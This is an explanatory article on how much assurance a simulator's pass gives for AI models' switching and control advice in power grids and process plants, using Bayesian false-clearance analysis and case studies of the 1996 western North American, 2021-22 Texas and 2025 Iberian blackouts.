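# When a simulator's agreement with an AI model's advice gives real assurance in safety-critical engineering

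## What does it mean for a simulator to agree with an AI model's advice?

Power grids, chemical plants and similar systems have to stay within limits. A power line overheats and sags if it carries too much current, and a vessel can hold only so much pressure. Operators stay within these limits by switching equipment and adjusting settings, and they have long used simulators (software that computes how a physical system would respond) to test a change before making it. More recently, engineers have begun to let AI models suggest the changes. The AI model may be a language model like those behind chatbots, or a neural network or controller that learned its behaviour from data. It recommends a specific action, such as opening a particular line or lowering a reactor's feed rate. Because this advice can read well but be physically wrong, a common safeguard is to run it through a simulator and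 act only if the simulated system stays within its limits.

People then say that the simulator agrees with the AI model. "Agrees" can refer to several different findings, and some deserve much more trust than others.

### Propose, simulate, decide

Usually, an AI model proposes an action, a simulator computes the consequence, and a fixed rule passes or rejects it. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a full version from Imperial College London. Software monitors the plant's sensors and starts the cycle when a measurement leaves its permitted range. A language model then proposes a move. A digital twin, which is a simulator that engineers update with current measurements from one particular plant, simulates how the plant would behave after the move, and a checker compares that behavior with the plant's limits. If the simulated behavior breaks a limit, a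 rejection report identifying the limit goes into a new prompt, and the language model tries again. After a set number of failed rounds, the system hands control to a conservative fallback policy or to a human.

The assurance a pass gives depends partly on the simulation's inputs and on the rule for accepting an action. For process plants, *From Detection to Action* (2026) lists the inputs as the fault, the starting conditions, the state of the controllers, the proposed actions with their timing, and the interlocks, which are automatic devices that block unsafe operation. If the fault input names the wrong pump, the simulator predicts the behavior of a plant with a different fault. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the checker accepts an action only if the simulated plant spends limited time in unsafe conditions, reaches a safe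 state soon enough and stays there, and no valve or heater is pushed beyond its limits. A rule that checked only the final state would accept a recovery that overheated the reactor on the way.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), an early prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, applies the same design to power grids. An engineer types a request, such as raising the load at one point of a test network. The language model works out which calculations the request needs and calls pandapower, an open-source grid solver, to do them. Code then checks that the solver converged (reached a consistent solution), that power in and power out balance, and that voltages and line loadings are within limits. The language model writes up the result only after these checks, taking every number from a stored solver output. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam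 and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general design rule that no number reaches the operator unless a trusted tool computed it and it passed a check.

A second language model could in principle review the advice instead. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several kinds of check on a simulated chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which shut the plant down if no AI model intervened. When a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave the advice and the only check was whether the plant could execute the command, the plant shut down in 13 scenarios. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and operating limits cut that to 7, while a language model acting as judge raised it to 15. With three other language models, the checked versions had 5 to 8 shutdowns, so the bad result may be due more to the small model than to a weakness of judges in general. One of the checks was a digital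 twin, but this was a matched-model test, in which the same simulator served as both the twin and the real plant, so it could not show what happens when the two differ.

Language models are also slow compared with the equipment. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) therefore have the language model supervise a conventional controller. The model changes targets and constraints every few seconds or minutes, while the controller acts within milliseconds. They find few formal proofs that the combination is stable.

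### Where AI advice is in use

All the systems just described are research prototypes. GridMind ran on standard test networks, and the two Imperial College systems ran on a laboratory heater rig and a simulated plant. But some grid operators use AI models every day.

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has a tool called GridOptions in its control room. Koster's master's thesis with the company, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), says that the tool recommends ways to relieve congestion and the operators decide. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) adds that GridOptions screens switching options with fast power flow calculations, and that in early 2025 it covered eight substations and was fast enough only for day-ahead planning. This is close to a propose, simulate and decide process in which a person makes the final decision.

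Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has gone further with automation. Since 2025 its AI model has activated control energy by itself, buying the reserve power that evens out gaps between generation and consumption. Operators regularly check the results. Steiner's article for the company, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, mentions no simulator run before each activation, so AI advice in service is not always checked by a simulator first.

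Other tools are less directly involved in operating switches. California's grid operator, CAISO, has tried a language model on requests for planned maintenance. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes this as a pilot, while DISTRIBUTECH's conference announcement, *Here, at last*, describes it as a deployment. In April 2026 the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion, an assistant that helps control-room staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid, according to VDE (2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes more tools that the US Department of Energy is funding, including some to support operators in real time.

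*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that planners at two European operators are evaluating a tool from Elia Group, which owns transmission operators in Belgium and Germany. The tool proposes lines to open and substations to split. It uses a genetic algorithm, which searches by random variation and selection, rather than a trained AI model, but its proposals are then checked in the same way that an AI model's switching advice would need to be.

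### Opening one of three lines

Suppose three identical parallel lines carry 300 MW from a power station to a city, 100 MW each. Each line is rated to carry at most 160 MW. An AI model advises opening one of them, which means switching it out of service, perhaps for maintenance. The other two would then carry 150 MW each, which is within their rating, so the action passes the simulator's check.

Grid operators also apply the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single component. If f(e, o) is the flow on line e after outage o, and F(e) is that line's rating, then |f(e, o)| ≤ F(e) must hold for every line and every outage. If a storm takes out one of the two remaining lines, the last one carries all 300 MW, nearly twice its rating, so the advice fails the rule. Before the switching, the same storm would have left two lines with 150 MW each, within their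 ratings. The advice therefore makes a secure grid insecure, even though nothing overloads when the line is switched off.

Suppose the rating on file is wrong and the lines can really carry only 144 MW, 10% less. The simulator still uses the 160 MW rating, computes 150 MW, and passes the action, but in the real grid both lines are 6 MW over their limit. This is a false clearance, meaning that the simulator passes an action that then breaks a limit in the real system. The lower rating also means that the grid was not N-1 secure even before the action.

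| State of the grid | Load on each line in service | Against 160 MW on file | Against 144 MW in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines in service | 100 MW | within limit | within limit |
| All three, then one lost | 150 MW | within limit | overload |
| One opened on the AI model's advice | 150 MW | within limit | overload |
| One opened, then another lost | 300 MW | overload | overload |

### Three findings that go by the name of agreement

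In the arrangement described above, agreement means that the advised action passed the simulator's limit checks. An action can pass without being a good one. Opening the line passes the simple check, but so would leaving it closed. Acceptance can also mean less than staying within limits. The Elia Group tool accepts a switching action if it reduces overloads, because planners deal with the rest afterwards, partly by paying power stations to change their output. On one of the two grids that Westerbeck and colleagues studied, the best accepted option still left 905 MW of N-1 overload, summed over all lines, down from 2,637 MW.

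Agreement can also mean that a conventional solver reaches the same answer from the same problem statement, without using the AI model's proposal. For instance, an optimal power flow solver searches for the cheapest generator settings that respect the limits. An AI model that independently finds the same settings has very probably solved the problem as stated, which a limit check alone can't show. Often, though, the two answers aren't independent. Jin and colleagues report 100% success at this task for every language model they tried on a 118-node test network, and Rojas and colleagues built an agent for electric-vehicle charging that reproduces the best schedule a conventional optimiser finds. In both cases the language model got its answer by calling the solver, so the match is useful evidence that it called the solver correctly, but not an independent check of the answer.

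Agreement among AI models has a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues also asked six language models to name the five lines in the 118-node network whose loss would do the most harm. Five models returned the same list and a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, swapped one line for another and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer, and they acknowledge that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the others missed, in which case the five models agreed on a list that was not the worst case.

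In the remaining sense, agreement means that the simulator computes nearly the same voltages, flows or temperatures as the AI model predicts. A close match shows that the AI model is a good stand-in for the simulator, but it does not make the action safe. In the three-line case, an AI model that predicts 300 MW on the last line after a further loss matches the simulator perfectly, but that flow overloads the line. The action still passes the simple check even if the AI model is badly wrong and predicts 120 MW on each remaining line.

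The AI model, the simulator and a separate solver can all agree that an action is safe and be wrong because the line rating on file is wrong. For example, the file may list a rating of 160 MW, which is too high. The AI model predicts 150 MW, the simulator computes 150 MW and passes the action, and the solver also finds that one line can come out of service. The lines then overload because all three relied on the rating in that file.

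### What each kind of simulator computes

A steady-state power flow takes the generation and demand at each point of a grid and computes the voltages and line loadings once everything has settled. The full (AC) version solves nonlinear equations by repeated approximation. The DC version treats all voltages as normal and ignores losses, so the flow between points i and j simplifies to (θi − θj) / xij, where θ is the phase angle of the voltage and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The three lines share their load equally because their reactances are equal. The DC version leaves out voltage problems and reactive power, the part of the power that swings back and forth and helps to hold voltages up.

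The DC calculation is fast. On one grid, the DC stage of the Elia Group tool evaluated 768,064 switching combinations in three minutes. The tool then runs AC calculations with an N-1 check on a selection of the promising ones, and on the other grid only 16.9% of these candidates passed. About a quarter failed because the AC calculation showed that overloads were no better or that more lines were overloaded, although the DC calculation had shown an improvement. Many others failed because the AC calculation did not converge, which can result from a real voltage collapse, a poor starting guess or faulty data. Westerbeck and colleagues suspect voltage collapse in many cases but did not separate the causes. Rejecting such candidates is the cautious choice, and OperAItor similarly counts a failed numerical solution as a plant stop.

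A dynamic simulation describes how the grid gets to its settled state and whether it gets there, which neither version of power flow does. It steps through differential equations for the generators and their controllers over the seconds after a switching action or a fault, and it can show generators falling out of step with one another or an oscillation that grows. With one line open, the power station in the example has a weaker tie to the city, and a fault might throw it out of step even though the power flow shows no problem. Dynamic simulation needs good data on each controller, it covers only the disturbances that someone chose to run, and the versions for large grids usually smooth out the fastest electrical effects. It also takes time. The Elia Group tool has to finish within 15 minutes, so it leaves checks of dynamic stability and short-circuit currents to the operators.

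A process simulator calculates how material and energy move through a plant. The one in OperAItor represents a reactor and a distillation column with 113 variables and advances in six-second steps. For example, it models the condenser, which turns vapour from the top of the column back into liquid. The pressure rises at a rate equal to the vapour arriving minus the vapour condensed, divided by a constant for the capacity of the equipment. If cooling weakens, less vapour condenses and the pressure rises until a protective trip shuts the plant down, unless something changes first. The simulator is greatly simplified. It uses a single pressure for the whole top of the column, and Vyas and Mercangöz altered the chemistry so that the reaction runs in a liquid at about 336 K (63 °C), whereas industry runs it in a gas at much higher temperatures. They say they built the simulator to study responses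 and interventions, not to predict how a commercial acetone plant would behave.

### Verification, validation and assurance

So a simulator can solve its equations perfectly and still be a poor guide to a real plant. Engineers verify a simulator by checking whether it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking whether those equations and data describe the real system well enough for the intended use. The false clearance on the three lines was a validation failure, since the simulator correctly calculated 300 divided by 2 as 150.

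In one logged GridMind run, the solver converged on the 118-node network and the checks found no broken limit, with the busiest line at 3.97% of its rating. But the total load was 4,242 MW and the total generation only 3,868.4 MW. Generation has to cover load plus losses, so at least 373.6 MW was unaccounted for. In its write-up, the language model noted the gap and suggested that the two totals might use different conventions or that the calculation might have shed some load without reporting it. It also rated the convergence as good. Until someone finds the cause of the gap, a pass from such a run gives little assurance.

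Papers on AI models often use "verification" and "validation" differently. The "verification gate" of Rojas and colleagues and the "validation agent" of Vyas and Mercangöz both compare results with limits but don't test the simulator.

Assurance is a stronger claim than any of these. It means justified confidence, based on evidence that other people can inspect, that the action will keep the real system within its limits. A pass is one piece of that evidence, and its weight depends on how often the simulator passes actions that later fail. Measurements of the real equipment and engineers' past comparisons of the simulator with the real system are also evidence. For the three lines, getting assurance would mean running the N-1 check and finding out where the 160 MW figure came from.

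## How much should a simulator's agreement raise confidence?

Passing a simulator check is strong evidence that advice is safe if unsafe advice rarely passes, but almost worthless if unsafe advice passes nearly as often as safe advice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the amount by which a pass should raise confidence.

Suppose an AI model gives 10,000 pieces of advice and 10% of them are unsafe, meaning that they would break a limit in the real system. Suppose also that the simulator passes 98% of the safe advice and 5% of the unsafe advice. (These figures are illustrative.) Then 8,820 of the 9,000 safe actions pass, and so do 50 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. Of the 8,870 actions that pass, 50 are unsafe, which is about 0.56%. In symbols:

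P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(pass) = (0.05 × 0.10) / 0.887 ≈ 0.0056

The false clearance rate is the share of actions passed by the simulator that fail in the real system. In *SimVerity*, a study of AI agents that control smart homes, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) write it as Pr[V_T = fail | V_Q = pass], where V_Q is the simulator's verdict and V_T is the verdict in the real home. They stress that a value holds only for the scenarios and the property used to measure it. In one of their campaigns, the number of false clearances ranged from 0 to 240 out of 240 passes, depending on what counted as success.

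People easily confuse the 0.56% with the 5%. The 5% describes the simulator: it is the share of unsafe actions that pass. The 0.56% is the share of passed actions that are unsafe, which also depends on how often the AI model gives bad advice. With the same simulator and a worse AI model that gave unsafe advice 30% of the time, the 0.56% would rise to 2.1%.

Bayes' rule in odds form separates the prior odds from the effect of the check. Before the check, the odds that an action is safe are 9 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe), which is 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6, so the odds become about 176 to 1. Any large increase in this ratio has to come almost entirely from lowering the 5%. Halving the 5% would double the ratio, while raising the 98% to 100% would increase it by only 2%.

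*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) likewise requires all safety evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure it describes, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts its probability if the claim is false, and divides the result by the sum of the two. Strong evidence scores close to 1 and useless evidence scores 0. The pass in the example scores (0.98 − 0.05) / (0.98 + 0.05) = 0.90.

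In their own example, which scores 0, developers have checked a test oracle (a means of judging whether test results are correct) extensively against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the oracle's good record is no evidence that it judges the changed ones correctly, because it would have done equally well on the old version whether or not it is sound for the new one. Likewise, if engineers last compared a simulator with a plant before a refit, that comparison is no evidence that the simulator is accurate for whatever the refit altered.

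### Failures that the simulator omits

Now suppose that a fifth of the unsafe advice is unsafe because of something the simulator leaves out, such as a worn valve or a relay setting that nobody entered. The simulator cannot distinguish these 200 actions from safe ones, so it passes 98% of them, or 196. It still passes 5% of the other 800 unsafe actions, or 40. That makes 236 false clearances among 9,056 passes, a rate of about 2.6%, more than four times the earlier figure.

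Improving how the simulator handles what it already models hardly helps. Even if it caught all 800, the 196 would still pass along with the 8,820 safe actions, and the false clearance rate would be 196 / 9,016, or about 2.2%. More generally, if a share m of the unsafe advice looks safe to the simulator, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 1/m. Here m is 0.2, so a pass can multiply the odds that the advice is safe by at most 5. Finer time steps or a more exact solution don't change m. To lower it, someone has to add the missing equation or data. A second simulator helps only if it catches cases that the first one misses.

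| Advice that is unsafe before the check | After a pass, nothing omitted | After a pass, a fifth omitted | A fifth omitted, perfect on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.56% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 7.9% |

The calculation assumes that unsafe advice whose failures the simulator omits passes exactly as often as safe advice, which is probably a little pessimistic for some plants. An action that overheats an unmodelled part may also push a modelled temperature past its limit, and the simulator would then reject it.

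A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows m. Running the simulator more often doesn't reveal it, because the results can't show what the simulator omits. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such probabilities. They prefer rough judgments of low, medium and high, but say that trying out a range of values, as the table does, can be very enlightening. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied their method to an argument about the misuse of AI models for cyberattacks. It similarly says that comparative judgments of confidence are likely to be useful before a deployment decision, even if the method can't deliver an absolute probability.

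### Why a rejection often carries more weight than a pass

In the first version of the example, the simulator rejects 1,130 actions, of which 950 (84%) are unsafe. The likelihood ratio for a rejection is P(reject | unsafe) / P(reject | safe) = 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, compared with 19.6 for a pass.

The gap widens when the simulator omits something. If it omits a fifth of the failures, the ratio for a pass drops from 19.6 to about 4.2, while the ratio for a rejection drops only from 47.5 to 38.2. This is because breaking one limit is enough to make an action unsafe. If the simulator correctly finds a broken limit, the rejection is right whatever else it left out. But a pass is right only if every limit holds, including those the simulator doesn't compute.

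A rejection is also more useful to the engineer than agreement, because it identifies a particular line or vessel to check. Either the advice is bad or the simulator is wrong about that equipment, and either is worth knowing.

This depends on the simulator rarely rejecting safe advice. If it rejected 40% of safe advice, a rejection would have a ratio of only 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, while a pass would have a ratio of 12. The Elia Group tool may tend to reject safe advice, since it rejects every switching option whose AC calculation fails to converge, whatever the cause.

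### Why a high agreement rate says little

Developers tend to report how often a simulator's verdict matches reality. Zhan and colleagues call this Verdict Fidelity, Pr[V_Q = V_T], and keep it separate from the false clearance rate. In the example with nothing omitted, the simulator correctly judges 8,820 safe actions and 950 unsafe ones, so it agrees with reality 97.7% of the time. With a fifth of the failures omitted, agreement falls only to 95.8%, but the false clearance rate more than quadruples.

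The rate of agreement with reality is even less informative when unsafe advice is rare. If 1% of the advice is unsafe, the simulator with nothing omitted agrees with reality 98.0% of the time, while a program that passes everything without checking it agrees 99% of the time.

Weather forecasters met this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing routine tornado forecasts, and he claimed that they were 95.6% to 98.6% accurate, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the full count:

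| | Tornado came | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |

The tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts were still informative, but their likelihood ratios show that his tornado warnings were much stronger evidence than his all-clears. He was about 21 times as likely to forecast a tornado when one came as when none did. His all-clears, which correspond to a simulator's passes, were only about 2.2 times as likely when no tornado came as when one did, because he gave the all-clear before 23 of the 51 tornadoes.

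Agreement can also look good because of how people collect the cases. Zhan and colleagues warn that near-perfect agreement can come from a checker that hardly ever passes anything, or from an audit that omits hard-to-observe trials without reporting it. They therefore publish the number of passes, rejections and abstentions next to every rate. For a safety decision, the useful figures are how many passed actions were carried out and how many of those failed.

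### Can anyone verify a simulator?

The 5% in the example would usually come from comparing the simulator with measurements. People have long disputed how much such comparisons can establish, and the best-known version of the dispute began with groundwater. In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) argued that groundwater simulators embody scientific hypotheses, which people can test and invalidate but never prove.

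Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. By "verification" they mean demonstrating that a simulator is true, which is much more than the engineers' check that it solves its equations correctly. They hold that such a demonstration is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the stated terms can matter. Natural systems are open. A groundwater simulator requires values for how easily water moves through the rock everywhere, but the data are always incomplete, and hydrologists usually measure on a much smaller scale than the simulator's cells. The measurements also depend on further assumptions.

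A good match with observations doesn't prove that a simulator is correct, even though a correct simulator would match them. Inferring correctness from the match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding that person at home doesn't show that it is raining, because they may have stayed in for another reason.

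Different simulators can produce the same output, and two errors in one simulator can cancel, often without anyone being able to tell. For instance, a grid simulator might understate the current in a cable and overstate the cable's resistance, and so compute the right voltage. If engineers then replaced the cable and entered the new resistance correctly, the voltage would come out wrong. A mismatch does show that something is at fault, though it may not show what. The same asymmetry exists between a pass and a rejection when a simulator checks a model's advice, but here the simulator itself is being tested.

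Their complaint about calibration seems to me the most practical part of the paper for anyone who relies on a simulated pass.

Modellers tune uncertain inputs until the output fits past data. Some hold back part of the data for a test, but Oreskes and colleagues say that simulators typically do badly on it and the modellers then tune again, so the held-back data become part of the tuning. In Bayesian terms, a simulator tuned until it fits would have fitted whether or not it was right, so the fit has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five groundwater forecasts, none of which proved accurate, even though simulators of this kind often reproduce the past well.

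On their account, a simulator can still be confirmed by degrees. Each match makes it more probable that the simulator is sound, and numerous, varied matches provide stronger support. This fits Bayes' rule, under which the odds that the simulator is sound can keep growing but never reach certainty as long as a faulty simulator could have produced the same matches.

### The engineers' reply

De Marsily, Combes and Goblet answered Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992, writing that they would settle for "engineering confidence" rather than certainty. They thought it pointless to question the conservation of mass or, in most applications, the standard law for flow through porous rock, as Andréassian (2023) recounts in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. The parameters and the geometry are uncertain, and one way to check them is to test the simulator on data not used to build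 it. The same division holds for a power grid, where the circuit laws behind a power flow calculation are not seriously in doubt but the line ratings on file may well be wrong.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, turned this into a definition, in which validation means that a simulator is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. People have to specify the simulator's purpose, the criteria and the context before testing it, and validate it again if the context changes. Rykiel agrees with Oreskes and colleagues that a good match can't prove the underlying theory, but denies that validation was ever meant to. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, adopt a US Department of Defense definition that also ties validation to the intended uses.

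Oreskes and colleagues reply that if "adequate" means adequate for showing that a waste site complies with the regulations, someone still has to ask whether the regulations are adequate. They also object that the word "validated" encourages people to report success. *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry* (2012) likewise grants that the engineers' usage is common and may be useful in law, but calls it contrary to scientific practice.

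The two sides are partly answering different questions. Andréassian notes that a simulator can predict well yet fail to explain why its predictions hold. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the planets circling the Earth, is the classic case of being right for the wrong reason. An operator who wants to open a line needs a good prediction but doesn't need a true theory, so the engineers are right that operators can act on a simulator that is fit for its stated use. Operators also can't wait for certainty, because leaving the grid as it is has its own risks.

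But Oreskes and colleagues are right that a simulator's good record doesn't guarantee accuracy in new situations. An AI model may propose an action unlike any that operators have tried, and a simulator that matched past data through cancelling errors may be wrong about that action. Their warning still applies to a power grid, which is not a closed system, but with less force than to an aquifer, because people built the grid, know most of its parts, and can compare a prediction with measurements soon after a switching action instead of decades later. That makes it feasible to count false clearances.

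*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) combines ideas from both sides in its proposal for simulators that are neural networks trained on recorded data. Such a simulator needs only enough fidelity for a declared use, as the engineers say, but its developers must also state the conditions in which it is valid, and it must reject cases outside them. Its results count as assurance evidence only after someone has measured, within those conditions, how well success in simulation predicts success in reality.

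A claim of "fit for use" then needs to state how often false clearances occur and what they cause. An operator who carries out 20 passed actions a day would meet a false clearance about every nine days at a rate of 0.56%, and about every two days at 2.6%. The lower rate might be tolerable if the usual result is a brief overload that operators can reverse, but neither rate is tolerable if the usual result is a ruptured vessel.

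## What happens when the simulator leaves out or misstates something that matters?

The worn valve and the wrong line rating in the earlier examples were invented. Real blackouts are better cases because engineers can later enter the recorded failures into the simulator that planners were using and see whether the simulated grid collapses too. People ran the grids in the cases described here, but that matters little because a simulator's result for an action doesn't depend on who or what proposed it.

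### The western North American blackout of 1996

On 10 August 1996, the power grid of western North America split into four disconnected parts, and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes what happened when the three engineers, who worked at the Bonneville Power Administration, a grid operator in the Pacific Northwest, simulated the event.

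At 15:42, a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to neighbouring lines and loaded some of the smaller ones to 115% of their thermal ratings. Voltages in the area stayed low for five minutes. Then two more lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary power plant began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power on the main route to California started to swing up and down about every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary trip, the lines between Oregon and California tripped.

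Damping determines whether such swings die out. The swings shrink when damping is positive, stay the same size when it is zero, and grow when it is negative. The recordings showed damping of about zero at first, then −2.66%, and finally −7.62% shortly before the break-up. Each cycle multiplies the size of the swing by exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²)), where ζ is the damping ratio, so the two negative figures mean growth of about 18% and 62% per cycle.

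Kosterev and colleagues set up the simulator with measurements from just before the event and entered the recorded sequence of failures. For everything else they used the standard database, which the region's utilities had assembled for planning and operational studies. The simulated grid stayed stable and its swings were well damped. Its voltages did not decay, and its frequency dipped only 60% as far as the real frequency after the McNary trips. Anyone who had run these failures through this simulator beforehand would have seen the grid survive them.

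It took five changes to reproduce the event:

| Part of the grid | In the standard database | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current link to southern California | Two terminals with simple controls, holding power constant | Four terminals, some of which reached their control limits as voltages fell, so the link began to swing too |
| Automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations to restore frequency | Absent | Raised output at three hydro plants and loaded the weakened lines further |
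| Governors of large steam turbines | Raise output as soon as frequency falls | Many probably did not respond for minutes |
| Voltage controls on the lower Columbia River | No slow controls or limiters | Slow controls and limiters held back the plants' voltage support |
| Customers' demand | Draws constant current | Included many motors, in air conditioners and irrigation pumps |

Some of these omissions were conventional. Kosterev and colleagues say engineers typically left out automatic generation control because dynamic simulations usually cover seconds. The slow voltage controls at the river plants also work over minutes. The slow controls mattered this time because voltages had been low for five minutes before the swings began. The simple model of the direct-current link was probably good enough while the link held its power constant, as it did at first. A steam turbine's response depends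 on how its operators run the boiler, which a standard governor model doesn't include.

The paper doesn't explain why the database treated demand so simply. Probably nobody knew how many motors were running in each area at a given hour, and constant current was a convenient compromise.

All five simplifications made the simulated grid sturdier than the real one, so their errors added up instead of cancelling.

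### Solar plants in Texas

The equipment has changed since 1996. Solar plants, batteries and most new wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, power electronics that convert direct current to alternating current. Software and settings determine what an inverter does in the first fraction of a second after a fault. The grid simulator therefore needs a set of equations and settings, called a plant model, to represent each plant.

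On 9 May 2021 a fault at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, reduced that station's output by 192 MW. Protection cleared the fault normally and the event should have been minor, but solar plants up to 200 miles away cut their output by a total of 1,112 MW. On 4 June 2022 another fault near Odessa led to the loss of 1,711 MW of solar output and 844 MW from conventional power stations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated both events with its Texas regional body.

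The largest single cause in 2021 was that inverters lost track of the timing of the grid's voltage wave, which they measure to stay in step with the grid. A fault can make the wave jump. In other plants, the inverters shut down because of a brief overvoltage at their terminals. The simulators that planners use for large grids generally represent the three phases of the supply as one balanced average and smooth out the wave's details. NERC pointed out that these simulators can't reproduce several of the causes, however carefully someone sets them up. Electromagnetic simulators, which compute the wave itself, can reproduce them if they contain the inverter's real controls and settings, but they are far slower.

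If an N-1 check of the 2021 fault had removed only the gas-fired station, it would have tested a loss of 192 MW, roughly a seventh of the true loss. Even an accurate calculation for that smaller loss would give no assurance about the fault.

NERC has since found that the problem is widespread. It issued an alert about deficient inverter plant models in 2024, and in May 2025 it issued one in its most serious category about both the performance and the modelling of these plants. Some models, for example, have the manufacturer's default settings when the plant uses different ones. A planner usually can't detect this error by running the model, because the response looks plausible. Finding it requires the settings from the site or a recording of a real disturbance.

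### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely in the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, describes the blackout in *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on its 49-member investigation. A power plant can absorb reactive power as well as supply it. Absorbing it lowers the voltage, so if a plant that was absorbing disconnects, the voltage rises.

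The checks before the blackout gave no warning of a collapse. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the grid was N-1 secure in all the operators' coordination calculations that morning. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the previous evening, and another had replaced it overnight. On the morning of the blackout, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ran security assessments and concluded that the grid didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

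From 12:03, two episodes of power swings disturbed the grid. Operators damped the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports. Both measures also raised voltages, because a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces more reactive power than it uses. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and voltages were within limits.

Large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW in less than a minute. Spanish rules had most of them run at a fixed power factor (pf), so the reactive power Q they absorbed stayed proportional to the active power P they generated, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, write this as Q = κP, with κ = tan(arccos(pf)). For a power factor of 0.98, κ is about 0.203, so when output drops by 500 MW, the plants absorb about 100 Mvar less reactive power. This raised voltages when the plants should have been helping to lower them.

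At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage. It had been delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. Nineteen seconds later plants near Badajoz tripped, losing 727 MW, and within two more seconds plants in five provinces shed 928 MW. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants still connected. By 12:33:24 the grid had collapsed.

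Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV. The voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer was only 417.9 kV when it tripped, and Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives the voltage there after the trip as 424 kV. A steady-state N-1 check on the loss of that transformer would therefore find no violation at that substation. At Badajoz, the last control-room readings before the trips were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, just under the limit.

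The plants tripped because their relays measured the local voltage, which can differ from the voltage on the 400 kV grid. Many Spanish solar and wind plants share a local network that connects to that grid through a transformer, and the relays are on the local side. The transformer can adjust its ratio to keep the local voltage steady, but the first adjustment typically comes after 10 to 60 seconds, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The voltage at some points on the 400 kV grid rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, so the local voltage could go too high while the transmission voltage was still acceptable. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that the investigators found relays with thresholds below the required values, and some that tripped without any delay.

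As Albustami and Taha explain, the contingency analysis that control rooms run in real time computes steady flows and transmission voltages. It doesn't include the trip settings of relays inside plants. A full dynamic simulation can include them, but only if someone has entered every relay and setting.

The simulator's data may also have overstated how well the generators would control voltage. Red Eléctrica describes checking in advance that enough generators required to control voltage will be running. If such a check assumes the full response that the rules require from each generator, it overstates the actual response, because several large generators met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) notes that the investigators had found the same mismatch on earlier occasions,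 so engineers could have measured it before the blackout.

Another gap was that grid operators had no measurements of most small rooftop solar systems. Many of these systems seem to have tripped as voltages rose, which is partly why the net demand of local grids rose by about 317 MW in the minute before the first large trip.

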